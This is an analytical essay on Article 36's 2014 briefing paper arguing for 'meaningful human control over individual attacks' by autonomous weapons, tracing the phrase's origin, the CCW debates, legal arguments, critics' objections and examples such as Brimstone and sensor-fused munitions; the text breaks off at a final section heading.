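# Article 36's 2014 briefing paper on autonomous weapons and the idea of "meaningful human control"

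## The paper, its authors and the origin of the phrase

*Key areas for debate on autonomous weapons systems* is a four-page briefing paper that Article 36, a British non-profit organisation, wrote for government delegates in May 2014. The delegates met in Geneva from 13 to 16 May for the first United Nations meeting devoted to autonomous weapons systems, meaning weapons that, once activated, use sensors and software to select and attack targets without further human action. Article 36 asked states to adopt an explicit legal requirement "that there be meaningful human control over individual attacks". It called this a "first principle" and did not set an exact threshold. It argued that existing law implies, but does not state, that humans must control when, where and how armed forces use weapons, and that growing autonomy could erode that expectation.

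### The treaty and the law behind the request

The meeting took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. According to Human Rights Watch (2014), 118 states belonged to it that year. They meet every year in Geneva and make new rules by adding protocols to the treaty, which has five. They decide by consensus, so in practice any member can block a proposal.

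Article 36's *The road ahead for autonomous weapons* described the difficulties campaigners faced in the CCW. A state would first have to propose a mandate for discussion, and then nearly every active member would have to agree to a second mandate to negotiate. The members had reached agreement on blinding lasers in 1995 and explosive remnants of war in 2003, but not on anti-vehicle mines. The treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions were negotiated outside the CCW after it had not done enough. Article 36 still expected the issue to go to the CCW, because the major military powers were members, non-governmental organisations could speak and circulate papers, and the General Assembly was the only obvious alternative within the UN.

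International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs how attacks are carried out. Its rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that strike civilians and fighters without distinction. The rule of proportionality requires a commander to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage before attacking. The rule of precaution requires attackers to verify their targets and take all feasible steps to limit civilian losses. Article 36 applied the phrase "meaningful human control" to individual attacks rather than to weapons because whether an attack is lawful depends on the circumstances at the time.

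Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must also determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The organisation Article 36 takes its name from this provision. In Britain, the legal team of a Ministry of Defence doctrine centre carries out these reviews, according to a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft (UK Ministry of Defence, 2011). Article 36 criticised that note in the paper that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control".

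### From a ban to a standard of control

Article 36 entered the debate on autonomous weapons by calling for a ban. In its April 2013 press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, it described itself as the first non-governmental organisation to have done so, in March 2012. The claim is narrow, because the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics, had already proposed in its *Mission Statement* (2009) that governments discuss prohibiting armed autonomous systems. A majority at ICRAC's 2010 Berlin workshop had also voted for a statement that favoured prohibition outright.

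The early case for a ban rested on a comparison with landmines. In *Ban autonomous armed robots*, Bolton, Nash and Moyes argued that a mine and an armed robot both respond to a signal with force, whether it is the pressure of a foot or a shape on an infrared sensor. They called this "killing by machine" and wanted to ban fully autonomous targeting, although they allowed that missile defence might need to be considered separately. Their piece does not use the phrase "meaningful human control".

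In October 2012, representatives of seven organisations met in New York and set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban on autonomous weapons. Article 36 was a founding member. It sat on the campaign's nine-member steering committee when the campaign launched publicly in April 2013, and it hosted the launch in London.

A month before the launch, the House of Lords questioned a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, about autonomous weapons. He replied that "the operation of weapons systems will always—always—be under human control" (Hansard, *Armed Forces*, 2013). The Ministry of Defence's doctrine note, written two years earlier, was rather different. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The ministry wrote that it would then be "only a small technical step"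 to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without consulting a human. This would be "entirely legal", according to the note, if the controlling system could be shown to assess the principles of the law properly and to satisfy the rules of engagement.

The ministry added caveats to the passage. It expected software testing to be slow and very expensive, thought proportionality and distinction would be especially hard for a machine, and had no current intention of developing systems without human intervention in the chain of command over weapons. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since Lord Astor was making a promise about policy and the note was about what the law would permit. The ministry has since withdrawn and replaced the note.

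*Killer Robots*, a policy paper that Article 36 posted on 19 April 2013, identified the term "human control" itself as the problem. Nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters. Lord Astor had told the Lords that some naval defensive systems could operate in automatic mode, but that naval personnel would always be involved in setting the parameters. If that is enough for human control, the aircraft in the doctrine note is also under human control, because somebody chose its search area and target type. On that reading, the minister's promise ruled out almost nothing. Article 36 needed a word to distinguish substantive control from control in name only, and it chose "meaningful". Its minimum requirements were adequate information, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome.

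The choice of word reflected a disagreement about whether the law sets a standard of result, which good enough software could meet, or requires a person to do the judging. The ministry treated distinction and proportionality as problems that a machine might one day solve. Article 36 called this "rather naïve". It argued that no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, so the rules call for a moral judgement by someone who is free to obey them or not. It conceded that existing rules neither explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons nor explicitly require meaningful human control.

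The British government held that existing law was sufficient and had no plans to call for a ban. Article 36 argued for a treaty in either case. If the government believed the law already excluded fully autonomous weapons, it should support a treaty that made this explicit, and if it believed the law allowed them, a new rule was needed even more.

"Human control" on its own was not new. The Berlin workshop had warned in 2010 of "the loss of human control over the maintenance of security". The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, used the phrase in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons, which require a person to keep control over the selection of targets. For its general standard, however, the department chose "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

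The origin of the longer phrase is clearer. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), states that Article 36 coined it and cites the April 2013 policy paper. The attribution is not wholly independent, since UNIDIR had consulted Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, among other experts. But it is specific and was made little more than a year after the policy paper appeared.

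### Heyns's report and the decision to meet

The issue reached the UN's human rights system through Christof Heyns, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reported to the Human Rights Council. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) called on states to declare national moratoria on testing, producing, transferring and using what he termed lethal autonomous robotics until they had agreed on an international framework. He also asked for a high-level panel to study the issue.

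Heyns's case was more guarded than the campaigners'. He accepted that such weapons would not act out of panic, revenge or anger, and that they might comply with humanitarian law in some settings, such as a traditional battlefield where a system was set only to return fire. But he doubted that they could recognise a soldier in the act of surrendering, or judge proportionality when the value of a target keeps changing. He also argued that even if the machines saved lives on average, it might be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill, in which case no level of technical competence could justify their use.

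Heyns pointed out, as Article 36 also would, that a weapons review under the 1977 protocol is an internal process that relies on the state's good faith, and that nobody can oblige a government to disclose the result. He therefore wanted states to be more open about their review procedures.

The South China Morning Post's *UN urges freeze on robot weapons* reported that when Heyns presented the report to the Council on 30 May 2013, he said that human beings should retain "meaningful control over weapons of war". Article 36 had posted its policy paper six weeks earlier, but it is unclear whether Heyns took the word "meaningful" from Article 36.

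Governments then moved fairly quickly. By mid-November, 44 states had spoken publicly on the subject, according to ICRAC's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots takes significant step forward at UN*. On 11 November the French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, chair of the annual CCW meeting, proposed a mandate for three days of informal expert talks on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *First year of campaigning* reports that 18 states responded and none opposed it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013) notes that the final report, which the parties adopted on 15 November, gave the talks four days.

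Article 36 announced the same day that the world had moved a step closer to outlawing killer robots. This was only loosely true, because the mandate covered discussing a rule but not negotiating one. The chair was to report on the talks "under his own responsibility", which, the Arms Control Association explained, meant that participants did not have to approve the text. The consensus rule would therefore not apply in May, and a new term could circulate among delegations and enter the record without any state having accepted it.

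### From the November memo to the May paper

Article 36 prepared a text for each of the two meetings. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, the three-page memo for the November 2013 session, supplied most of the wording of the May 2014 paper. Both texts have the same sections on target recognition and on limits of space and time, cite Lord Astor's promise, and end with a survey of 1,000 Americans, 55% of whom opposed autonomous weapons. The 2014 paper still dates that survey to "earlier this year", an error carried over from the 2013 memo.

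The changes are mostly at the front. In November, Article 36 offered delegates a "key question", namely what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks. In May it put the answer it wanted on the first page, as a principle for states to write into law, and followed it with four requests to governments:

- to reaffirm that people must exercise "meaningful (or sufficient or appropriate)" human control over weapons, and to express concern about future weapons that could operate without it;
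- to explain how people control existing weapons, especially those that governments call "automatic" or "semi-autonomous", and how this practice informs their policy on future ones;
- to explain how national policy defines human control or its equivalent;
- to support an explicit prohibition, in international law, of weapons systems that operate without meaningful human control over individual attacks.

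Article 36 had already argued for a positive obligation of this kind to the British government in April 2013, so the legal requirement was less new than a comparison of these two texts suggests. The November memo was the more tentative of the two, written for a meeting that had not yet decided whether to discuss the subject. Even in May, two of the four requests were only for explanations, which a government could give without favouring any treaty.

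The words in brackets in the first request were also a concession. Later in the paper, Article 36 listed "significant", "proper" and "necessary" as other possible adjectives, and "human judgement" or "human involvement" as other possible nouns. "Appropriate" and "judgement" are the American directive's terms, so a delegation tied to that policy could agree without adopting a campaigner's phrase. This flexibility made the request somewhat less precise. Later in 2014, UNIDIR said it thought "judgment" was more passive than "control" and saw this as a point in favour of Article 36's wording.

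The May text is stricter about the role of programming. In the November memo, Article 36 asked how far computer programming could "operate as a form of 'human' control". In May it asked how far programming could "augment or enable" such control, which no longer suggests that software might replace the person.

In November, Article 36 had written that unacceptable autonomous weapons should be subject to a "pre-emptive ban", without saying which weapons those were. The May paper drops this wording and defines the prohibited weapons as those that lack meaningful human control. Article 36 had explained the reason in its earlier paper on the road ahead. A ban on a type of technology needs a description of that technology, but the sensor, computer and weapon may be in different places, and the same system may run autonomously one day and under direct control the next. Defining the ban by the absence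 of control avoids that difficulty, but makes the prohibition only as clear as the word "meaningful".

Article 36 also added the British Brimstone missile to its examples of weapons that already find their own targets, and it quoted a speech that Heyns gave in Florence in April 2014, three weeks before the Geneva meeting. Heyns proposed that states decide at once, before anyone deployed autonomous weapons, that humans "should retain meaningful control over each decision to launch a potentially deadly attack". Article 36 likewise wanted states to first accept the principle of human control over each individual attack, in a form that was "meaningful not formulaic", and then work out the details.

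## What "meaningful human control over individual attacks" means

Article 36 argued from two examples of weapons that it expected everybody to reject. The first roams freely and kills people without reporting back to a human operator. Article 36 thought it unlikely that any state would argue for releasing it. The second has an operator who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. This operator is "in the loop", to use the older description of control, but a wire from the light to the trigger could do the same job. Article 36 concluded that people must have some control over a weapon and that the control must have some substance.

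The prediction about states held up at the May 2014 meeting. Wareham (2014) writes in *Report on Activities*, published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, that no country vigorously defended fully autonomous weapons, although the Czech Republic and Israel each spoke about their desirability. But accepting this premise commits a government to very little. Somebody always sets some parameters before releasing a weapon, so a state can reject weapons that operate without any human control and still keep every system it plans to build.

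The fire button is the harder example. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) credit a similar scenario to a 2012 article by Peter Asaro of ICRAC. They compare the button-presser with a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot also relies entirely on sensors and computers and may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre still consider the pilot in control, because the pilot knows the missile, the likely targets and the overall situation, and can judge whether the shot is lawful. On their view, the button-presser's problem is having no grounds to refuse, not getting the information from a machine. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) adds that such a person is likely to become a legal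 and moral scapegoat.

### How much the operator has to know

Article 36 based its standard on the law of armed conflict. The people who plan or decide on an attack cannot apply the rules of distinction and proportionality without some idea of what the weapon will do. Article 36 therefore held that they need enough information, and enough control over the weapon, to predict how it will operate and what effects it will have in that particular attack. Control stops being meaningful below some threshold, and Article 36 wanted states to make staying above that threshold a legal duty. Boillot (2014), in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014*, explained on Article 36's behalf that a treaty would establish a positive obligation of control and, by doing so, prohibit weapons that operate without it.

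The 2014 paper does not list what such control consists of. Article 36 had given a list in April 2013, which it described as not necessarily complete:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason why any specific object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon in that setting.
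- **Action.** A human operator must start the attack by a positive action.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The person at the fire button meets the requirement for action but not the one for information. The list is also stricter in one respect than the paper that followed it. It requires that an operator know why a system has suggested a specific object, which is possible only if the system makes its suggestion before the attack. Nobody can know this in advance if the weapon finds its own target after launch. By 2014 Article 36 was asking for enough information to predict the weapon's effects, which a commander might have without knowing exactly which object the weapon will hit.

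"Adequate" is a loose word, but the alternatives also have problems. In May 2014 ICRAC proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of rapidly suspending the attack. Scharre objected in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* that this standard, read strictly, would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. Horowitz and Scharre therefore preferred Article 36's wording, and took "adequate" to mean enough for a person to make an informed decision about whether the action is lawful.

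If existing law already implies this duty, it is less obvious why a new one is needed. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two schools. One treats meaningful human control as a principle of design and use that helps armed forces comply with the existing rules. Under the other, which they call maximalist, a weapon that lacked such control would be illegal even if it could satisfy every existing rule. Article 36 answers that new weapons could erode a duty the law leaves unstated. That answer depends on what counts as an attack.

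### Why control attaches to individual attacks

The meaning of "attack" determines how often somebody has to make a judgement. In a background paper for the CCW's April 2016 meeting, Richard Moyes of Article 36 examined what Additional Protocol I requires. An attack must be directed at a specific military objective. An object is a military objective only if attacking it offers a military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and the people who plan the attack have to assess that advantage. They must also be able to cancel or suspend the attack. Moyes concluded that a machine cannot take over this task. A weapon programmed to fire at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle carries out a process rather than applying the law, and a commander has to anticipate that process when deciding whether the attack is lawful.

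A single approval for a whole campaign would not be enough, because commanders might find the expected harm of a large operation acceptable overall even though some of its individual strikes were unlawful. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which Heather Roff and Moyes wrote for the same 2016 meeting, therefore places control at the tactical level, the lowest at which the law requires a human judgement. It does not count orders from the operational or strategic level as control over the attacks beneath them. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, also asks for control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations".

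Suppose a commander launches one weapon that strikes several vehicles. Article 36 accepted in 2013 that an individual attack may include a number of target objects, so the commander need not decide separately on each vehicle. If the vehicles are a column of tanks on a stretch of road the commander knows well, one judgement can cover them all. Moyes then imagined the group spread over an increasingly wide area. As it spreads, the commander knows less about what surrounds each vehicle, and at some point can no longer make a reasonable legal assessment. Moyes conceded that the law alone does not show where that point lies. Additional Protocol I gives a partial answer. It forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separated military objectives in a town, or a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective, but it has no equivalent rule for open country.

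A system that makes many attacks over several hours is harder to justify. Suppose an armed aircraft patrols for six hours and strikes whatever matches its target description. The commander knew the area at launch, but people have since moved in and out, and the commander may no longer want the same things destroyed. Article 36 wrote in 2013 that control ceases to be meaningful if a weapon undertakes multiple attacks that each require timely consideration of the target, the context and the effects. Under Roff and Moyes's rule, a human must judge and order each further attack before the system may carry it out.

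The aircraft's operators could reply that the whole patrol is one attack. The protocol does not clearly rule this out, because it defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary without limiting their area or duration. For Moyes, the central danger was that autonomy could gradually stretch the idea of an attack from the tactical level towards the strategic, so that people would make fewer and fewer legal judgements without openly breaking a rule. Moyes thought weapons reviews would not prevent this, because the reviewers would be applying legal terms whose meaning the weapon was changing.

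This is the best reason Article 36 gave for making an implicit duty explicit, but the duty has the same weakness. A requirement of control over each attack is only as strict as the definition of an attack. Article 36 acknowledged in 2014 that the boundaries of an attack needed discussion, and two years later Roff and Moyes still described how far apart the targets could be and how long the attack could last as open questions "to some extent".

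### The argument from humanity

The legal argument could allow a weapon so predictable that a commander could foresee its effects over a large area and for many hours, because the commander might then have all the information the law requires. In *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, Thomas Nash (2014), a director of Article 36, made an argument that depends less on the state of technology. He told delegates it was not enough to ask whether armed forces could use autonomous weapons in compliance with distinction, proportionality and precaution. He argued that humanitarian law and human rights law both rest on principles of humanity, which "can be seen to require deliberative moral reasoning, by human beings, over individual attacks". He concluded that states should prohibit weapons and attacks that do not allow such reasoning, and thought they would need a new legal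 instrument to make this explicit.

Nash worded the central claim cautiously, and a government could accept the principles of humanity without accepting that they require this. Deliberation is also scarce in ordinary combat. Horowitz and Scharre point out that soldiers entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. The officer who ordered the raid may have had time to deliberate, but that moral reasoning happens earlier and at some distance from the killing, as it does when an officer plans a mission for a machine. To distinguish the two cases, Nash has to explain why the soldier's split-second choice counts as human reasoning and the machine's does not. Asaro's presentation to the meeting the day before suggests one explanation. According to Article 36's summary in *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, Asaro argued that taking a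 life requires considering that life, and that a machine could not understand its value.

Nash also mentioned the Martens clause, an 1899 treaty provision that refers states to the "laws of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience" where no other rule applies. The clause may give public opinion some legal weight. Article 36 had ended its paper by claiming that many people instinctively recognise a moral line against giving machines the power to target and kill human beings, citing the American survey mentioned earlier as evidence.

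Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran the survey through the polling company YouGov from 10 to 12 May 2013. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports that 39% of the 1,000 respondents strongly opposed the trend towards completely autonomous weapons in war, 16% somewhat opposed it, 16% somewhat favoured it, 10% strongly favoured it and 18% were not sure. The margin of error was 3.6 percentage points, so the 55% who opposed the trend were a majority, though not a large one.

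Article 36's endnote misreports the rest. It says that "of those who did not outright oppose" the weapons, only 10% strongly favoured them, 16% somewhat favoured them and 18% were not sure. These figures add up to only 44% because they are shares of all respondents. Among the people who did not oppose the weapons, about 23% strongly favoured them, 36% somewhat favoured them and 41% were not sure. The mistake does not affect the 55% figure. It did not originate with Article 36, since the same wording appears in Carpenter's own announcement of the results, Duck of Minerva's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013).

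The endnote also reports that opposition was highest among active-duty troops, but the evidence for this is thin. Well under 1% of American adults were on active duty in 2013, so a representative sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than ten of them.

Article 36 identified Carpenter only by university. By the May 2014 meeting, the two had a closer connection. The delegation list that Wareham reproduces names Carpenter as a consultant on Article 36's team, and Carpenter presented the survey at a side event there. The polling was a year old by then, and nothing suggests that Article 36 paid for it. Carpenter later explained, in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), that the survey was meant to test Human Rights Watch's claim of widespread public revulsion. Still, Article 36 should have told delegates about the connection in the endnote.

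A bigger limitation is the question's wording, since YouGov asked about weapons that make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop". The answers show that most Americans disliked removing the human altogether, which is the part of Article 36's argument that hardly anyone disputed. YouGov did not ask about the person at the fire button or how much an operator should know. In a second question, 53% supported a campaign for a treaty requiring "human involvement in all decisions to take human life", but Article 36 considered involvement alone insufficient.

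Two later polls commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found similar opposition. In December 2018, 52% of Americans and 54% of Britons opposed autonomous weapons, according to Amnesty International. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that a December 2020 survey of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries found 62% opposed and 21% in favour.

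### The objection that the phrase is vague

Most critics have objected to the word "meaningful". UNIDIR, which was sympathetic to the idea, noted in 2014 that people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks", so it was unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. It called "meaningful" "inherently subjective", because people attach different meanings to the same facts. Even "human control" could mean that an operator makes every critical decision, or merely that engineers have designed a reliable and predictable system. UNIDIR also asked how anyone could maintain control when an enemy jams communications, or when both sides' machines act faster than people can follow.

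Crootof showed that states could sign the same treaty while disagreeing about what "meaningful human control" requires. One state might require a human to approve each action, another might accept a human who can veto the weapon's actions, and a third might regard the original programming as enough. Horowitz and Scharre feared that the phrase would then become an "empty platitude" that appeared to resolve the issue without doing so.

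The law of war has long worked with undefined terms. UNIDIR noted that treaties prohibit weapons that cause "unnecessary suffering" or have "indiscriminate effects" without defining either expression. Crootof thought vagueness could even be an advantage, since states often agree on a principle first and work out its content later, and a flexible rule can adapt to new technology. But in her own example, the general rule could not settle whether anti-personnel mines were lawful. Campaigners argued that the mines were already unlawful because they were inherently indiscriminate. The United States replied that self-deactivating mines were not, and the states that wanted a ban had to negotiate a separate treaty. Similarly, a bare requirement of meaningful human control would probably rule out merely pressing a fire button but leave governments disagreeing about almost every weapon they might actually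 build.

Crootof's remedy was an "interpretive floor" made up of the existing rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution. States may interpret meaningful human control as they like so long as they do not weaken those rules, and they should reject any definition that puts control ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians. She gives the example of a commander choosing between a precision-guided munition and a bomber with a human pilot. The pilot may offer more human control, but the guided munition may kill fewer civilians and put fewer soldiers at risk.

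Crootof and Article 36 disagree on this point. Crootof uses her floor to judge a definition of control largely by its results. Nash considers human moral reasoning necessary in itself, so a weapon that killed fewer civilians could still be unacceptable. They would agree about a machine that performs worse than people, so their disagreement matters only if machines come to perform better.

Crootof also doubted that control would secure accountability, the last of Article 36's requirements from 2013. An operator might make an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon, and the weapon might then do something unexpected that seriously violates the law. The operator would be known, but on Crootof's reading of international criminal law nobody would be guilty, because nobody had acted wilfully. She proposed a separate system of liability, "war torts", to establish the fault of states and compensate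 victims.

### The key elements of 2016

Moyes answered the complaint about vagueness by arguing that the choice of adjective hardly matters, since any alternative to "meaningful" would be equally vague until states agreed on what control consists of. In the 2016 background paper, Moyes proposed four key elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information, so that the user knows what the attack is meant to achieve, how the weapon works and where it will operate;
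- a timely decision by a human to activate the weapon, and the possibility of timely intervention afterwards;
- accountability to a certain standard.

This version expands the 2013 list, mainly by adding requirements on the technology and the possibility of intervening after launch. Accountability now extends beyond the commander to the organisations that produce the weapon and supply the information. The demand for intervention is weaker than it sounds, because Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to intervene in place of a human, and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days.

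Under these elements, good engineering alone cannot amount to control, because a weapon's predictability depends on where someone uses it as well as how it works. In equally complex environments, a larger area or a longer period of independent operation means less control. A machine may not choose its own military objective without human authorisation. On this account, a government could not claim that programming a weapon in advance was all the control it needed.

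Moyes wrote that each element of meaningful human control involves a test of "sufficiency", but gave no figure or procedure for applying it. Roff and Moyes expected governments to decide what was sufficient politically, according to their wider interests. Moyes suggested that the CCW could begin by defining lethal autonomous weapons systems as weapons with elements of autonomy that operate "without the necessary forms of human control". A government could accept that definition and agree that all such weapons were unacceptable while still maintaining that it owned none.

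## The test of weapons already in service

Article 36 asked governments to explain how they control their existing weapons, so that they would not talk only about weapons nobody owned yet. It argued that a government that could not explain this would struggle to show that anyone could use an autonomous weapon lawfully, or to judge a future one in a weapons review. In a later appeal, Article 36 added that the explanations were essential for evaluating current conduct.

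On the opening day of the meeting, Norway said that a number of highly automatic weapons were already in use, but within such tight limits of space and time that people kept meaningful control over them (*CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2014). Article 36 applied similar reasoning to two particular weapons.

### Two weapons that find their own targets

A sensor-fused weapon is a munition that someone releases over a chosen area and whose sensors then search for a matching object and strike it. Article 36 named the American CBU-97 and CBU-105, which aircraft drop, and two artillery shells, the SMArt 155 and the BONUS. An attack has five steps:

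1. A person chooses the target area and positions the weapon's search area over it.
2. The person fires or drops the weapon. From then on, the commander has no control over what it hits within that area.
3. The sensors search for objects that match a set of parameters, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine.
4. The software accepts the first object that matches.
5. The weapon detonates and drives an explosively formed projectile into the object.

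The American version, as Scharre describes it, scatters a series of small "skeets" with infrared sensors, and each fires at a hot object beneath it.

Brimstone is a British anti-tank missile that entered service in 2005. Its radar looks for targets along its path and compares each return with a target signature in its memory. If a return does not match, the missile ignores it and keeps searching until it finds a match or destroys itself. Users can program it to start searching only after it reaches a given point, which lets it fly safely over friendly forces. They can also program it to accept targets only inside a designated box.

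People control both weapons by setting the target description, the area and the time. Somebody may have written the target description long before the battle, so the commander may be left to decide only the area and the time.

Asking how a person controls a weapon avoids an argument about whether the weapon counts as autonomous. Marsh (2014), in *Defining the Scope of Autonomy*, a policy brief for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, quotes a Royal Air Force publication that calls the Brimstone missile "fully autonomous". The Ministry of Defence, however, reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand intent as well as a human does, which excluded Brimstone. Marsh warned that governments might support a ban but set the threshold of autonomy so high that the ban would affect nothing they wished to deploy.

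### Proxy indicators and the school bus

A sensor can detect heat, shape or a radar return, but not whether something is a lawful target. The software therefore treats the detected feature as the sign of a valid target. Article 36 called such features "proxy indicators", and noted that for people they could include biometric data. Its example was the sensor-fused weapon. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus in a combat zone also has an engine, so its heat signature could match that of an armoured vehicle.

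Article 36 complained that neither the makers of these weapons nor the states fielding them had published which civilian objects might match the target profiles, or what testing they had done to find out. It said this made it difficult to accept that states were fully implementing existing law, or that they should give such mechanisms more authority. The complaint was new in the May paper. In its November 2013 memo, Article 36 had used the school bus example but asked only what research states had undertaken. A government could reply that publishing a target profile would help an enemy disguise its tanks. That is a fair reason to keep the profile secret, but a weaker one for not disclosing whether anyone had tested the weapon against buses.

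The Royal Air Force text that Marsh quotes gives cars, buses and buildings as examples of what the Brimstone missile rejects. Article 36 told delegates that the missile rejects non-matching returns but left out these examples. The text includes no test results to support them, but they are relevant to whether a bus is at risk from Brimstone.

A weapon that finds tanks by their engine heat could identify every tank correctly and still attack one whose crew is trying to surrender. Article 36 asked whether it could be acceptable to use a weapon known to misidentify a certain percentage of objects, and how a commander can apply the law without knowing what those objects might be.

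How well Brimstone's autonomous mode suited an operation depended largely on the surroundings. Marsh judged the mode "ill-suited to contemporary operations", especially in Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement required a human to monitor each engagement until the missile hit. The Ministry of Defence urgently commissioned an additional laser seeker so that an operator could select the target and guide the missile to it. Article 36 quoted this account but did not mention Marsh's next example, from Libya in September 2011, when British forces fired 24 Brimstones in radar mode and destroyed seven or eight vehicles travelling in a convoy.

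The Libyan case would have supported Article 36's argument. British forces used radar guidance against a convoy in Libya, but in another war they required a person to watch the missile all the way to its target. This suggests that inspecting a weapon is not enough to determine whether it is under human control.

### How area and time limit what a commander knows

Article 36 argued that if a weapon searches a small, fixed area for a short time, a commander should know what else in the area is at risk. It also wanted little time to pass between choosing the area and attacking it.

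An example with my own figures, not Article 36's, shows why. Suppose a commander wants a weapon to search a circle with a radius of 500 metres, and has just confirmed that there is no bus inside it. A bus at 50 km/h covers about 280 metres in 20 seconds, so for a 20-second search the commander also has to check a band 280 metres wide around the circle, which makes about 1.9 square kilometres in total. In 30 minutes the bus covers 25 kilometres, so for a 30-minute search it could arrive from anywhere within 25.5 kilometres of the centre, an area of about 2,040 square kilometres. Roads bend and buses stop, so the real area would be smaller. Even so, the commander's check of the small circle is good enough for the short search but nearly useless for the long one.

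The relevant period begins when the commander last saw the area, not when the weapon is launched. If the latest image is five minutes old at launch, a bus may already have travelled more than four kilometres.

Article 36 later added two factors to area and time. In *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), it told delegates that a user also has less control over a weapon's effects if the weapon uses broader proxy indicators, or works where more people and objects match them. The four factors can offset one another. Article 36 (2016) accepted that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) added that a weapon with a broad target profile might need tighter limits on area and time than one with a narrow profile.

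These factors do not set a maximum time or area for a weapon's use. In its 2017 paper, Article 36 turned them into questions for weapons reviewers, such as what other objects fall within a target profile and whether a commander can switch the system off. Reviewers can use them to rank two uses of a weapon by how much control each allows, but Article 36 acknowledged in the paper that they do not show where control becomes insufficient. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, Cook proposes a similar test of time and geography, with "discernment" as a third factor.

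### The warning about gradual erosion

Article 36 feared that these limits would gradually loosen. In its 2014 paper, it warned that claims of more sophisticated sensors and programming could lead states to let weapons operate independently "over ever wider areas for longer periods of time" as this became technically feasible or militarily expedient, eroding what people consider meaningful control today.

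This warning is in some tension with what Article 36 wrote in 2017. If a broad target profile calls for tighter limits, a better sensor with a narrower profile is a real reason to relax them. The warning is more convincing given that a better sensor removes only some of the commander's uncertainty. It may distinguish a tank from a bus far more reliably, but the commander still won't know who has since gathered beside the tank, or whether destroying it still offers any military advantage. Those uncertainties grow with area and time, however good the recognition is.

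The warning had mixed support as a prediction in 2014. Scharre found no clear trend towards removing people from the selection of targets. The US Navy once had an anti-ship missile that searched a wide area for Soviet vessels, but retired it in the 1990s. According to anecdotal reports from its officers, nobody properly understood how to use the missile, because a crew had to know roughly where the enemy was to know where to fire. The United States also developed a loitering munition, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, but never deployed it, and the later version included a human in the loop. Scharre thought armed forces had their own reasons to prefer a link to a human controller, since they do not want to hit their own side, kill civilians or waste expensive munitions.

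Scharre expected enemy jamming to test that preference. An unmanned aircraft that loses its link can still attack fixed targets a person chose beforehand, as a cruise missile does. Its owners may also want it to hunt for targets of opportunity or fire in self-defence, which would make it an autonomous weapon. Scharre thought states would inevitably face this choice as they developed new unmanned vehicles.

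Speed is the other military reason for autonomy. Some armoured vehicles carry active protection systems, which shoot down incoming rockets faster than a person can react. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can engage incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft under human supervision.

These systems are hard to judge by the area-and-time test. They protect a ship, vehicle or base and fire at a narrow class of objects, but they may stay switched on for a long time. A supervisor can shut one down, but perhaps only after it has fired at the wrong thing. In 2003 the American Patriot air defence system shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing the pilots. Scharre thought a major factor was that the operators did not fully understand the system. Better limits on area and time would not necessarily have helped the operators.

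### Scharre's objection to the minimum standards

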